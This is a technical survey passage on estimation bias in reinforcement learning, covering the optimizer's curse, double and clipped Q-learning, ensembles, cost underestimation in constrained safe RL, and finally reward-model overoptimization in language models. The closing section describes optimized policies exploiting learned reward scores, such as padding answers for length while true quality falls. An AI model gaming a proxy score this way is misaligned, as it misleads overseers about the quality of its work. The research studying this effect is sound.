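The agent doesn't know the new state's true value, so it uses its highest estimate for any action there, or its lowest if lower values are better. Selecting an estimate this way causes the optimizer's curse.

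van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, report Thrun and Schwartz's calculation. Suppose the new state has m equally good actions, and the errors in their estimates are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε. On average, m random points divide this interval into m + 1 equal parts, each 2ε/(m + 1) long. The highest point is one part below the top, so the maximum is too high by

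ε − 2ε/(m + 1) = ε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

With two actions, this is 0.33ε. With ten, it is 0.82ε.

### How the error compounds

Training a critic on its own estimates is called bootstrapping. In *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021) model it as a series of rounds. Each round recalculates every target and adds a new random error to every estimate.

Suppose every state has ten equally good actions, and the estimates are already too high by b on average. The highest of the ten is then too high by b + 0.82ε, and the next round multiplies this by γ:

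new b = γ · (b + 0.82ε)

With γ = 0.99, b is 0.81ε after one round and 51ε after 100 rounds. It stops growing when the old and new values are equal, at

b = 0.82ε · γ/(1 − γ) ≈ 81ε

With γ = 0.9, it would level off at about 7ε. These figures are for a bad case, in which actions are tied in every state. If one action is better than the others by more than 2ε, the errors can't change which estimate is highest, and taking the maximum adds no bias.

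An overestimate of 81ε for every action would not change the agent's choices, but overestimates that differ between actions can. Suppose the agent must choose between two regions that it can't leave once it enters, one with two equally good actions in every state and the other with ten. The overestimates level off at about 33ε and 81ε respectively, so the agent will prefer the second region even if its true value is 40ε lower.

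### A bound that allows any kind of error

Thrun and Schwartz's figure assumes independent errors. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver proved a lower bound that does not. Suppose the m actions in a state are equally good, their errors add up to zero, and the average squared error is C. Then the highest estimate is too high by at least

√(C/(m − 1))

There is a short proof. Let M be the largest error. No error e can be below −(m − 1)M, because the other m − 1 errors add up to at most (m − 1)M and the total is zero. Therefore, for every action,

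(M − e) · (e + (m − 1)M) ≥ 0

If we multiply this out and sum over all m actions, the terms linear in e cancel because the errors add up to zero. This leaves m(m − 1)M² − mC ≥ 0, which gives the bound.

The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent because it concerns a single set of errors, not an average over random draws. For ten actions and C = 1, the bound is 0.33. The overestimate is that small only if nine estimates are too high by 0.33 and one is too low by 3. Independent normal errors of the same typical size would give an average overestimate of 1.54.

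Van Hasselt and colleagues also produced the bias without random noise. They took ten equally good actions and fitted a polynomial to each action's exact values at a handful of states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states for each action. At almost every state, the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value. A more flexible polynomial passed through every sampled point but made larger errors between them, so the overestimates grew.

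### One estimate selects, another evaluates

Van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning in 2010. It keeps two estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and uses each new experience to update one of them, chosen at random. When it updates Q₁, the target is

r + γ · Q₂(s′, a\*), where a\* = arg max over a′ of Q₁(s′, a′)

The update to Q₁ uses Q₁ to select the action and Q₂ to evaluate it, and the update to Q₂ swaps these roles. Cross-fitting uses the same idea. If the two sets of errors are independent, Q₂ is no more likely to overestimate an action because Q₁ does. The overestimate then disappears when the actions are equally good.

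The deep Q-network (DQN) replaced the table of estimates with a neural network that learned to play Atari games from the screen. To keep training stable, DQN calculates its targets with an older copy of the network, called the target network, which it refreshes every 10,000 steps. Double DQN, the 2016 method of van Hasselt and colleagues, uses this copy as the second estimate, so it needs no extra network. The current network selects the action and the target network evaluates it.

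DQN overestimated its future rewards in all 49 games tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates rose sharply. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the rewards it earned. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN. Double DQN did better than DQN in 30 games and worse in 18. When games began from positions that a human player had reached, the median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%.

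Later agents have far surpassed these scores, and newer measurements show that Double DQN fixed only part of the problem. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) compared Double DQN's predictions with the rewards it later earned in 57 Atari games. It still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. The older copy of the network that Double DQN uses to check the current one shares most of its errors, so it's a poor check on them.

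Nagarajan and colleagues instead trained two estimates, using each to evaluate the other. They tried three versions, which differ in how much of the neural network the two estimates share. The table compares the versions' typical scores with Double DQN's.

| What the two estimates share | Bias | Score relative to Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| All layers except the last | Usually too high, but lower than Double DQN's in 42 of 57 games | 31% higher |
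| Only the early layers that process the image | Often too low | 32% higher |
| No layers | Lowest of the three, and often too low | 23% higher |

The first version beat Double DQN in 47 of the 57 games. More separation kept reducing the overestimates but did not keep improving the scores. When Nagarajan and colleagues also gave the fully separate networks separate data, the estimates fell further and performance became much worse. Each network then had less experience to learn from and no shared layers to make up for it.

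### Taking the smaller of two critics

Q-learning has to compare every action, which is impossible when an action is a continuous quantity such as the force a robot applies at a joint. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network, the actor, to produce actions that the first network, the critic, rates highly. The actor is an optimizer too, so it tends to find actions the critic overrates.

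Scott Fujimoto, Herke van Hoof and David Meger addressed this in 2018 with TD3, short for Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient. TD3 trains two critics and uses the smaller of their estimates. If π(s′) is the action the actor chooses in the new state, the target for both critics is

r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, π(s′)), Q₂(s′, π(s′)))

This is called clipped double Q-learning, and soft actor-critic (SAC), another popular method, also uses it. *Action Candidate Based Clipped Double Q-learning for Discrete and Continuous Action Tasks* (Jiang, Xie and Yang, 2021) explains that in TD3 the actor learns only from Q₁. The actor may therefore settle on an action that Q₁ overrates, but if Q₂ does not overrate it too, the target uses Q₂'s lower estimate and the error spreads less.

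Jiang and colleagues also give a reason to clip an estimate that isn't too high on average. In a single update, the second estimate may happen to be far too high, and training would pass that error on. However, taking a minimum can only lower the target, so clipping worsens any underestimate that double Q-learning already has.

If the two critics have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, and the action does not depend on those errors, the smaller estimate is too low by 0.56σ on average. Bootstrapping compounds underestimates too, so with fresh errors in every round and γ = 0.99, the estimates would end up about 56σ too low. The actual underestimate is smaller because the actor tends to choose overrated actions, which pushes the estimates back up, and because the critics' errors are correlated, as both learn from the same data and the same target.

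### Maxmin and larger ensembles

Clipping with two critics gives developers no direct way to adjust the bias. Maxmin Q-learning, which Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, proposed, lets them choose the number of estimates, N. It takes the lowest of the N estimates for each action, then the highest of these across the actions:

r + γ · max over a′ of min over i of Qᵢ(s′, a′)

For m equally good actions with errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, Lan and colleagues derive the average bias of the new state's estimated value:

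bias = ε · (1 − 2t), where t = the product of k/(k + 1/N) for k = 1 to m

With N = 1, this gives Thrun and Schwartz's result. As N grows, the bias approaches −ε.

| Number of estimates N | Bias with 2 actions | Bias with 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.33ε | +0.82ε |
| 2 | −0.07ε | +0.46ε |
| 3 | −0.29ε | +0.19ε |
| 4 | −0.42ε | 0.00ε |
| 8 | −0.67ε | −0.40ε |

Using four estimates is almost exactly right when there are ten actions but much too cautious when there are two, so no single N suits every state. The table also keeps ε fixed, but splitting the same data among N estimates makes each one noisier, and ε grows like √N.

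In seven small games, Lan and colleagues found that a neural network version of Maxmin matched or outperformed DQN, Double DQN and a method that averages estimates. They chose the best N from 2 to 9 for each game. In the three games where the Maxmin version clearly finished ahead, it learned more slowly at first.

Averaging several estimates reduces the overestimate but never removes it. The average of four independent estimates has half the noise of one, which roughly halves the overestimate. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (Schmitt-Förster and Sutter, 2024) averages N estimates and then subtracts an adjustable margin. When the agent stores a separate number for every state and action, the margin is the same for all of them, so it lowers the target without changing which action has the highest estimate. The margin has to shrink to zero during training for the estimates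 to converge to the correct values.

*Exploiting Estimation Bias in Clipped Double Q-Learning* (Turcato, Sinigaglia and colleagues, 2024) describes two other methods, which use larger ensembles. Randomized Ensembled Double Q-learning (REDQ) trains ten critics, takes the minimum over a random subset and updates the critics 20 times per step. Truncated Quantile Critics (TQC) trains five critics that each predict a range of possible outcomes, then discards the highest predictions before calculating the target. Both need considerably more computation than TD3.

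### When the correction goes too far

An underestimate can be harder to correct than an overestimate. An agent that overrates an action tries it and learns from the disappointing result, but an agent that underrates a good action may rarely try it and so get little evidence that the estimate is wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues, however, defended clipping by arguing that underestimating is preferable in actor-critic methods. The actor moves toward overrated actions and away from underrated ones, so overestimates have more influence on what it learns.

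Lan and colleagues built a small test in which either overestimation or underestimation could help. The agent can go right and receive no reward, or go left to a state with eight actions, each of which gives a random reward between −1 and 1 plus a small constant. When the constant was 0.1, going left was better, and ordinary Q-learning learned to do so fastest because it overestimated the value of the left state. Double Q-learning ended up with a worse policy. When the constant was −0.1, going right was better. All the methods eventually learned to go right, and double Q-learning did so fastest.

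Results in robot simulations also depend on the task. Turcato and colleagues trained TD3 with the minimum, the average or the maximum of its two critics. The minimum worked best and the maximum worst in four walking and hopping tasks, but the order was roughly reversed in two others, Reacher and Swimmer. So they designed a version that switches between the minimum and the maximum during training, depending on which earns more reward.

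Underestimates can also trap an agent, as Ren and colleagues show with two states and γ = 0.99. In the second state, both actions pay 1 per step forever, so its value is 100. In the first, the agent can stay and receive 1.1, or receive 1 and move to the second. Staying forever is worth 110, so that is the right choice. Every estimate has a fresh error between −1 and 1. Double Q-learning then has three fixed points, which are values that the next round reproduces on average:

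| Estimated value of the first state | Chance of choosing to stay |
|---|---|
| 110.0 | 100% |
| 101.2 | 92.9% |
| 100.2 | 62.2% |

In the last row, the value is 100.162 before rounding. Staying appears to be worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.162 = 100.26, and leaving appears to be worth 100. This gap is small compared with the errors, so the agent selects the wrong action 38% of the time. The average value of its selections is 0.622 × 100.26 + 0.378 × 100 ≈ 100.16, the same value we started with. The agent's mistakes make the first state look hardly better than the second, which makes the mistakes likely. When the value is 110, the gap between the actions is 10, which is too large for the errors to reverse. If all estimates start at zero and we follow the averages, the estimates end up at the values in the last row.

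Ren and colleagues prove that every such fixed point is the true value of some policy that acts partly at random. The figure of 100.2 is therefore an accurate forecast for an agent that makes this many mistakes, and is too low only compared with the best policy. They also found several fixed points for clipped double Q-learning, in a slightly different example. They partly correct the problem by using a second estimate of what the agent can achieve as a lower bound on the target.

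Ordinary Q-learning also does poorly in this example. The two actions in the second state are equally good, so taking the higher estimate inflates that state's value from 100 to about 133. By the same calculation, ordinary Q-learning then has a single fixed point, at which the agent chooses to stay only about 60% of the time. The example is therefore not a reason to go back to ordinary Q-learning, since double Q-learning at least has a good solution that it can remain in once it gets there.

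### Do clipped critics still help?

Since 2024, several studies have found that taking the minimum of the critics' estimates does more harm than good when something else already keeps the critics stable. The most common stabilizer is layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each layer of a neural network to a standard size. This limits how extreme the estimates can become, so an unfamiliar action can't receive an enormous one merely because it produces unusually large signals. Taking the minimum instead lowers the estimates in general.

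Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, tested more than 60 variants of soft actor-critic on 14 simulated robot tasks. Layer normalization reduced overestimates more than clipping or two newer methods that adjust the degree of caution. Clipping helped with movement tasks such as walking, but it significantly reduced performance on tasks that involved handling objects. Overestimation still mattered, since agents that overestimated more usually earned less reward.

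A related study, *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar result with critics of about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times the usual size, along with layer normalization and other stabilizers. Averaging the critics' estimates instead of taking the minimum was one of the changes that helped most, especially early in training and for smaller critics. The stabilizers were essential. On a set of difficult tasks with a simulated dog, the mean estimate was 58 with the study's design and about 120,000 with an ordinary network, although both averaged their critics. The ordinary network also earned less than a quarter of the reward.

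Two 2025 studies of humanoid robots help separate the effect of layer normalization from that of size. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained critics without layer normalization and found that the minimum generally did better than the average, though they recommend checking this for each task. Later that year, in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) added layer normalization, and the average did better. This evidence is only suggestive, because the studies also differ in other ways, including the main learning algorithm.

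Clipping can also help with more elaborate critics. *ADDQ* (2025) tested critics that predict a whole distribution of future rewards. In simulated robot tasks, clipping clearly outperformed both a single critic and an ordinary double estimator. It also outperformed *ADDQ*'s own method, which adjusts the correction separately for each state and action.

Stable estimates don't guarantee a good policy. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) examines agents with much smaller actor networks than usual, which cause their critics to underestimate values. Several stabilizers, including layer normalization, reduced the underestimation but did little to improve performance.

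*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) reports a larger drawback on a simulated walking task with four critic updates per step. An automatic check for runaway estimates flagged 17 of 32 runs with an ordinary critic and none of the 32 with layer normalization. But in the pairs of runs where neither critic was flagged, the agent with layer normalization earned only about a third as much reward, so a developer who looked only at the value estimates would have chosen the worse agent.

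## What happens when a reinforcement learner must keep a learned cost under a limit?

If the learner underestimates its cost, it tends to settle on a policy that exceeds the limit by about as much as the underestimate. The underestimate is the Q-learning bias with the sign reversed. The limit makes the error more harmful, because training uses the same estimate to decide how heavily to penalize cost.

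### One round of training

Researchers usually treat the task as a constrained Markov decision process. This consists of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward and a cost for every step, a discount γ and a limit d. A simulated robot might earn reward for moving toward a goal and incur a cost of 1 for every step it spends in a hazard. The cost value of an action is the average discounted cost from that step on:

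Q_c(s, a) = average of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

The limit d applies to the average of Q_c, so it needs the same discounting as the costs. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 25 per 1,000 steps, spread evenly, corresponds to a discounted limit of about 2.5.

The learner trains a reward critic and a cost critic and combines their estimates in the Lagrangian, Q̂_r − λ(Q̂_c − d), where λ is the penalty per unit of cost. One round of training has three steps:

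1. Update the critics. For a recorded step, the cost estimate moves toward c + γ · Q̂_c(s′, a′), where a′ is an action that the current policy would take in the next state.
2. Update the policy so that it favours actions with a higher Q̂_r − λQ̂_c.
3. Update the penalty: λ ← max(0, λ + α(Q̂_c − d)), where α is a step size.

Noise or missing data can cause step 1 to underestimate the cost of some actions. Step 2 then moves the policy toward those actions, and the next round uses their low estimates as training targets. In step 3, the underestimates lower λ.

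Suppose the limit is 10, the policy's true cost is 12 and the critic's estimate is 9. With α = 0.1, the penalty λ should rise from 2 to 2.2, but it falls to 1.9. The policy then takes more risk, and λ keeps falling until the estimated cost reaches 10 or λ reaches zero. If the critic is still 3 too low when the estimate reaches 10, the true cost is 13.

### Why cost errors do more damage than reward errors

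Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward estimate can be far off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly. A cost estimate has to be accurate in absolute terms, because training compares it with a fixed limit. Near the limit, even a small error matters. If the limit is 10 and the true cost is 10.1, λ should rise, but an estimate of 9.9 lowers it.

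Correct ranking isn't always enough for rewards either. Suppose the limit allows a risky action in only one of two situations, and the action would gain 5 in the first and 2 in the second. If the critic estimates these gains as 1 and 2, it still ranks the actions correctly within each situation, but the policy takes the risky action in the second situation and loses reward while staying within the limit.

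### A margin based on disagreement

Wu and colleagues measured the underestimate in SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a cost critic and a penalty λ to soft actor-critic. This method is off-policy, meaning it learns from stored steps, many taken by earlier versions of the policy. During training, the researchers ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared its average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. On two simulated robot tasks, the estimates were much too low and the policies did poorly at staying within the limit.

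Their remedy, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains an ensemble of four or six cost critics and replaces the single estimate with a cautious bound:

cautious cost = mean of the estimates + k · standard deviation of the estimates

Suppose six critics estimate a policy's cost at 7, 8, 9, 9, 10 and 11. Their mean is 9 and their standard deviation is 1.29. With k = 0.5, the value Wu and colleagues used in nearly all tasks, the bound is 9.6, and with k = 2 it is 11.6. If the limit is 10 and the true cost is 12, only the bound with k = 2 exceeds the limit and raises λ, and it is still below the true cost. The critics learn from the same data and differ only in their starting weights, so their disagreement doesn't reveal an error they all share. The bound was meant to overestimate the cost, but on a navigation task with rare costs it did not do so early in training.

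A margin also excludes policies that are actually within the limit, which can lower the reward. CAL tries to recover some of that reward with an augmented Lagrangian, which replaces λ in the policy update with

λ̃ = max(0, λ − κ(d − cautious cost))

where κ is a positive constant. With a limit of 10, λ = 2 and κ = 10, the penalty is 3 when the cautious cost is 10.1, 1 when it is 9.9, and zero when it is 9.8 or less. The penalty therefore reacts at once when the policy crosses the limit, without waiting for λ to change over many rounds. This keeps the policy close to the limit, so the new data come mostly from policies of that kind. As the critics learn from these data, they disagree less, the margin shrinks and the policy can use more of its budget. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the cautious cost gradually approached the true cost.

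Without the margin (k = 0), violations were much more common, and on two navigation tasks the policy never settled within the limit. Without the augmented term (κ = 0), reward and cost swung widely. Setting either constant too high reduced the reward or slowed its growth.

The benchmarks covered navigation among obstacles and running under a speed limit. CAL needed fewer steps to learn than the other off-policy methods. With far fewer steps and violations, it also matched the reward of the best on-policy methods, which learn only from fresh data. None of those methods stayed within the cost limit on every task, even after 5 million steps. CAL updated its networks 20 times per step on most tasks, more often than its competitors. But when Wu and colleagues gave the off-policy competitors more updates on two tasks, those methods earned more reward without reducing their violations.

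Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, with 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bids over four weeks. The system bids for advertising slots and tries to maximize advertisers' payments while meeting each one's target return on investment. It could update its policy only once a week, so a bad policy would stay in use for days. In the fourth week, CAL brought in payments of 226 on a normalized scale, compared with 26 to 96 for four other methods. Its violation rate was also lower, at 17.3% compared with 19.5% to 23.1%, but it still missed many targets. The methods differ in more than their cost estimates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the margin.

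### A memory of unsafe states

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) examines two on-policy methods for the same error. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) limits both the predicted cost of each new policy and its KL divergence from the old one. PID Lagrangian sets λ from the current excess over the limit, the accumulated excess and the rate at which the cost is rising. The researchers compared the critic's estimate with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both methods consistently underestimated the cost in several environments.

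Their remedy, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), adds an artificial cost near places where the agent has recently incurred a real one. It stores these unsafe states in a compressed form and compares each new state with the ten most similar ones in memory. If l is the distance to a stored state, then:

artificial cost = √( sum over the ten states of 0.001 / (l² + 0.001) )

Before rescaling, the artificial cost is 3.2 if all ten stored states match the new one exactly, 0.95 if they are all at a distance of 0.1, and 0.10 if they are all at a distance of 1. MICE multiplies this cost by a factor β and adds the result to the real cost in the critic's training target. β rises when the critic has underestimated the observed costs and falls when it has overestimated them. β also fades as training continues, which is a condition of the proof that the estimates converge to the correct values.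 Safety late in training therefore depends on the ordinary estimates being accurate by then.

Gao and colleagues trained each method for 10 million steps with six random seeds and a cost limit of 25. They report that MICE had no violations during training on four running tasks with speed limits. On four navigation tasks, it had far fewer violations than the comparison methods and similar or higher reward. The critic's error also approached zero. In a separate comparison on two navigation tasks, they tested the cost version of clipped double Q-learning, which takes the larger of two cost estimates. It reduced the underestimate but did not remove it.

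### Checking actions as the agent takes them

A cautious estimate can also block individual actions. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that does this after training. It uses the highest estimate from four cost critics, so one low estimate alone cannot make an action look safe. The paper describes this as a heuristic, and the method was more conservative on a running task where its prediction error was largest.

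*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) requires a policy already known to be safe. Before each action, its method adds the cost so far to a cautious estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy. If the total exceeds the budget, the safe policy takes over. For example, if the cost so far is 15 and the cautious estimate is 12, the total of 27 exceeds a budget of 25, so the switch happens immediately. This leaves less room for the optimizer's curse, because training does not change the safe policy to make its estimated cost look low.

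### How much does minimization explain?

Wu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both attribute the underestimate to minimization, which makes the lowest estimate too low for the same reason that the highest estimate in Q-learning is too high. This argument best fits a greedy update, where the target uses the lowest cost estimate among the actions in the next state.

But CAL and SAC-Lagrangian instead use a target based on the estimated cost of the current policy's own actions. If the policy were chosen independently of the critic, errors that average zero would leave this target unbiased. The bias therefore has to come from step 2, where the policy learns to prefer actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

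To calculate how strong this effect is in a simple case, suppose ten actions are equally good, and their reward and cost estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The policy picks the action with the highest Q̂_r − λQ̂_c.

| Penalty λ | Average underestimate of the chosen action's cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1.46 |
| Cost alone decides | 1.54 |

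When λ is zero, the policy ignores the cost estimates, so it doesn't favor actions whose cost is underestimated. The underestimate grows with λ, so it should be worst when the policy has been over the limit and training is pushing its cost down. Gao and colleagues also expect the bias to be strongest during violations.

*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) derives a similar bias in reward estimates for off-policy actor-critic methods, even without a greedy maximum over separate actions. It attributes the overestimate to improving the policy against a noisy critic. Minimizing the learned cost is therefore a plausible cause of its underestimation in SAC-Lagrangian.

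The minimization argument is a weaker explanation for the underestimate in CPO and PID Lagrangian. These methods collect new episodes with each new policy and fit the critic to the costs in those episodes. Random errors in the new data can't have influenced the choice of the policy that produced them. Gao and colleagues extend the argument to actor-critic methods, but only for a single small policy update evaluated with the same critic that guided it. Refitting the critic to new data should remove much of that error, although some may survive because the network keeps its old weights. Yet Gao and colleagues found a consistent underestimate in both methods.

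Another possible cause is that critics learn rare costs slowly. Suppose a critic's estimate starts at zero, the true cost is 20, and each update closes 1% of the gap. After 100 updates, the estimate is only 12.7, even though nothing has selected for low estimates. Rare costs can also be missing from the data. If one episode in 500 ends in a crash, a batch of 100 episodes has an 82% chance of containing no crashes.

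Li, Kooij and Spaan reported evidence for this cause in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026). On navigation tasks, their method underestimated the cost early in training and exceeded the limit. They attribute the underestimation to sparse cost signals. The bias later converged to zero. If minimization alone had caused it, we would expect it to persist unless the noise also shrank or λ fell to zero.

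Researchers could separate the two causes by holding a policy fixed and training a new cost critic on its episodes. If the new critic still underestimated the cost, selecting the policy could not be the reason. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues reports this test. The success of their remedies doesn't show which cause was responsible, because raising estimates that are too low helps in either case.

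The on-policy results also leave unclear how the underestimate leads to violations. In MICE's version of PID Lagrangian, λ depends on the current policy's average cost, which the learner can measure directly from fresh episodes, plus a predicted change. The prediction uses differences between the critic's estimates for successive states. Estimates that were too low by the same amount everywhere would not lower this prediction, so the violations must come from errors that vary between states. This fits an experiment in which Gao and colleagues replaced the artificial cost with a constant. The reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

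### A comparison in simulated traffic

COX-Q, a method from Li and colleagues, trains several critics to predict a range of possible costs. On tasks with frequent costs, it discards the lowest predictions, whereas Truncated Quantile Critics discards the highest predictions of reward. COX-Q also limits the estimated cost the agent may risk while exploring. Li and colleagues compared it with three other off-policy methods in a driving simulator, over 2,000 test episodes in each of three situations. An episode timed out if the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds.

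| Method | Collisions, overtaking | Collisions, intersection | Collisions, T-junction | Timeouts, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 194 | 33 | 55 | 2 |
| CAL | 186 | 23 | 36 | 19 |
| ORAC with the same type of critic as COX-Q | 97 | 18 | 28 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 99 | 12 | 21 | 5 |

ORAC, a method that explores actions with optimistic estimates of reward and cost, had few collisions but often failed to finish. COX-Q avoided this problem, although CAL had fewer accidents during training in all three situations. Even COX-Q went well over the cost limit, which Li and colleagues had deliberately set near zero. At the intersection, it had 12 collisions and two off-road accidents. At a cost of 10 each, these average 0.07 per episode before discounting, against a limit of 0.01. The researchers trained each method only once because training was slow, so the smaller differences may be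 due to chance.

### Learning from fixed data

An agent that can act in its environment will eventually incur the costs it underestimated, which gives it a chance to correct its estimates, but an agent that learns only from recorded data gets no such chance. The most dangerous actions may also be missing from that data because the people or programs that produced it avoided them.

Suppose a warehouse robot's expected harm is 0.1 times the square of its speed, but the data contain only speeds of 1 and 2 metres per second. The recorded harms are 0.1 and 0.4, and a straight line through them predicts a harm of 1.0 at 4 metres per second. If predicted harm is limited to 1.0, a policy rewarded for speed will choose 4 metres per second, where the true harm is 1.6.

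Earlier methods dealt with this in different ways. According to *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) uses a cost critic to screen actions while improving the policy. CPQ also assigns high costs to actions unlike those in the data. COptiDICE instead optimizes how often the policy visits each state and takes each action, subject to the cost limit.

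Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, raise the cost estimates of the actions that the new policy prefers. They subtract α times the policy's average estimated cost from the critic's training error, so the critic reduces its loss by giving those actions higher estimates. If an action has a frequency p in the data and q under the policy, and its ordinary training target is y, the best estimate in a simple table is

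Q̂_c = y + (α/2) · (q/p)

With α = 0.1, an action that is equally common in the policy's choices and in the data gets an increase of 0.05. An action that makes up 10% of the policy's choices but only 0.1% of the data gets an increase of 5. The correction is therefore largest where optimization has moved the policy furthest from the data, even if the unfamiliar action is safe.

As further safeguards, Guo and colleagues check the limit with an ensemble bound like CAL's and penalize the policy's KL divergence from a model of the recorded behaviour. They also prove a bound on how much the new policy's cost can exceed that of the recorded policy, but it is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and a KL divergence of ε, it allows an increase of roughly 10,000 · √(2ε) times the highest single-step cost. No policy's discounted cost can exceed 100 times the highest single-step cost, so the bound is useful only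 if ε is below about 0.00005.

In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) generate examples of the missing actions. They first score each recorded action by the worst discounted cost in the steps that follow. With their discount of 0.95, a cost of 1 ten steps later gives a score of 0.60, which is above their usual threshold of 0.5, so the action counts as unsafe. They then use a generative model to produce new combinations of states and actions, and keep those that look unsafe or unlike the data. They train the cost critic to give these examples an average estimate above a threshold, and the reward critic to give them a low estimate.

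Across nine simulated tasks, Tao and colleagues' method had an average cost of 0.08 times the limit and a normalized reward of 0.72. The method with the highest reward, 0.76, had an average cost of more than eight times the limit. Looking further ahead made Tao and colleagues' method safer but lowered its reward. On a running task with a four-legged robot, looking one step ahead gave a reward of 1.21 at 2.66 times the cost limit. With 14 steps, the reward was 0.83 and the cost was 0.07 times the limit, and with 32 steps both were zero.

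Both studies report safe results for their own methods, but their results for CPQ differ widely on running tasks from the same benchmark. The table gives costs as multiples of the limit.

| Task | CPQ, tested by Guo and colleagues | CPQ, tested by Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 14.7 | 0.71 |
| Hopper | 0.00 | 15.31 |
| Ant | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The studies' results differ on whether CPQ is safe on the first two tasks. Their results for COptiDICE are much closer, so different benchmark settings are unlikely to fully explain the gap for CPQ. A method that raises the cost of unfamiliar actions can apparently succeed or fail badly depending on details of its training, so a single set of benchmark runs is weak evidence that it will be safe elsewhere.

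Some methods appear to be less sensitive to the quality of the cost critic. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a cost critic to rule out unsafe actions in recorded data. Stopping the critic's training after 20%, 50% or 80% of the usual steps increased violations only slightly. However, a critic with less training does not necessarily underestimate the cost of the actions that the policy prefers, so this experiment may not have tested the effect of that error.

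## What happens when language models are optimized against learned reward and harm scores?

The true quality of a model's responses usually rises at first, then levels off or falls while the learned score keeps climbing. When a learned filter screens responses for harm, a longer search can also return harmful ones more often. Researchers have measured the effect on reward since 2022, and experiments on harm filters are more recent.

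### A large model in place of people

To find the point where quality starts to fall, researchers need to know the true quality of many responses, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred.

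The researchers then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They optimized a language model against each proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point. For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on N. If a response scores higher than a share u of the starting policy's responses, best-of-N makes it N · u^(N−1) times as likely. Averaging the natural logarithm of this factor over the chosen responses gives

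KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which is 1.4 for N = 10, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Two simple curves fitted the gain in gold score, R:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Each method has its own α and β.

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.16, the gain peaks at 1.0 when the KL divergence is 6.25, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. The gain would fall back to zero at a divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion responses, so best-of-N is unlikely to get that far in practice.

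Reinforcement learning doesn't slow down in this way, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. In the experiments, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. It also needed more divergence than best-of-N to reach either the peak or the decline, so the same KL limit can be too loose for one method and too strict for the other.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it with N up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a lower β, so optimization could go further before quality fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as much data helped, but repeating the same data four times did not.

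Two ways to limit the damage are to use an ensemble of reward models and to penalize unfamiliar responses. Gao and colleagues tested the more common KL penalty and found that it worked like stopping training early. At any distance from the starting policy, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

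Independent, normally distributed noise would not by itself produce the fall, because the true reward would still rise by a fixed share of any increase in the proxy's score, as in the shrinkage formula. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than anyone wants. The experiment did not isolate this cause, and heavy-tailed noise could also produce a fall.

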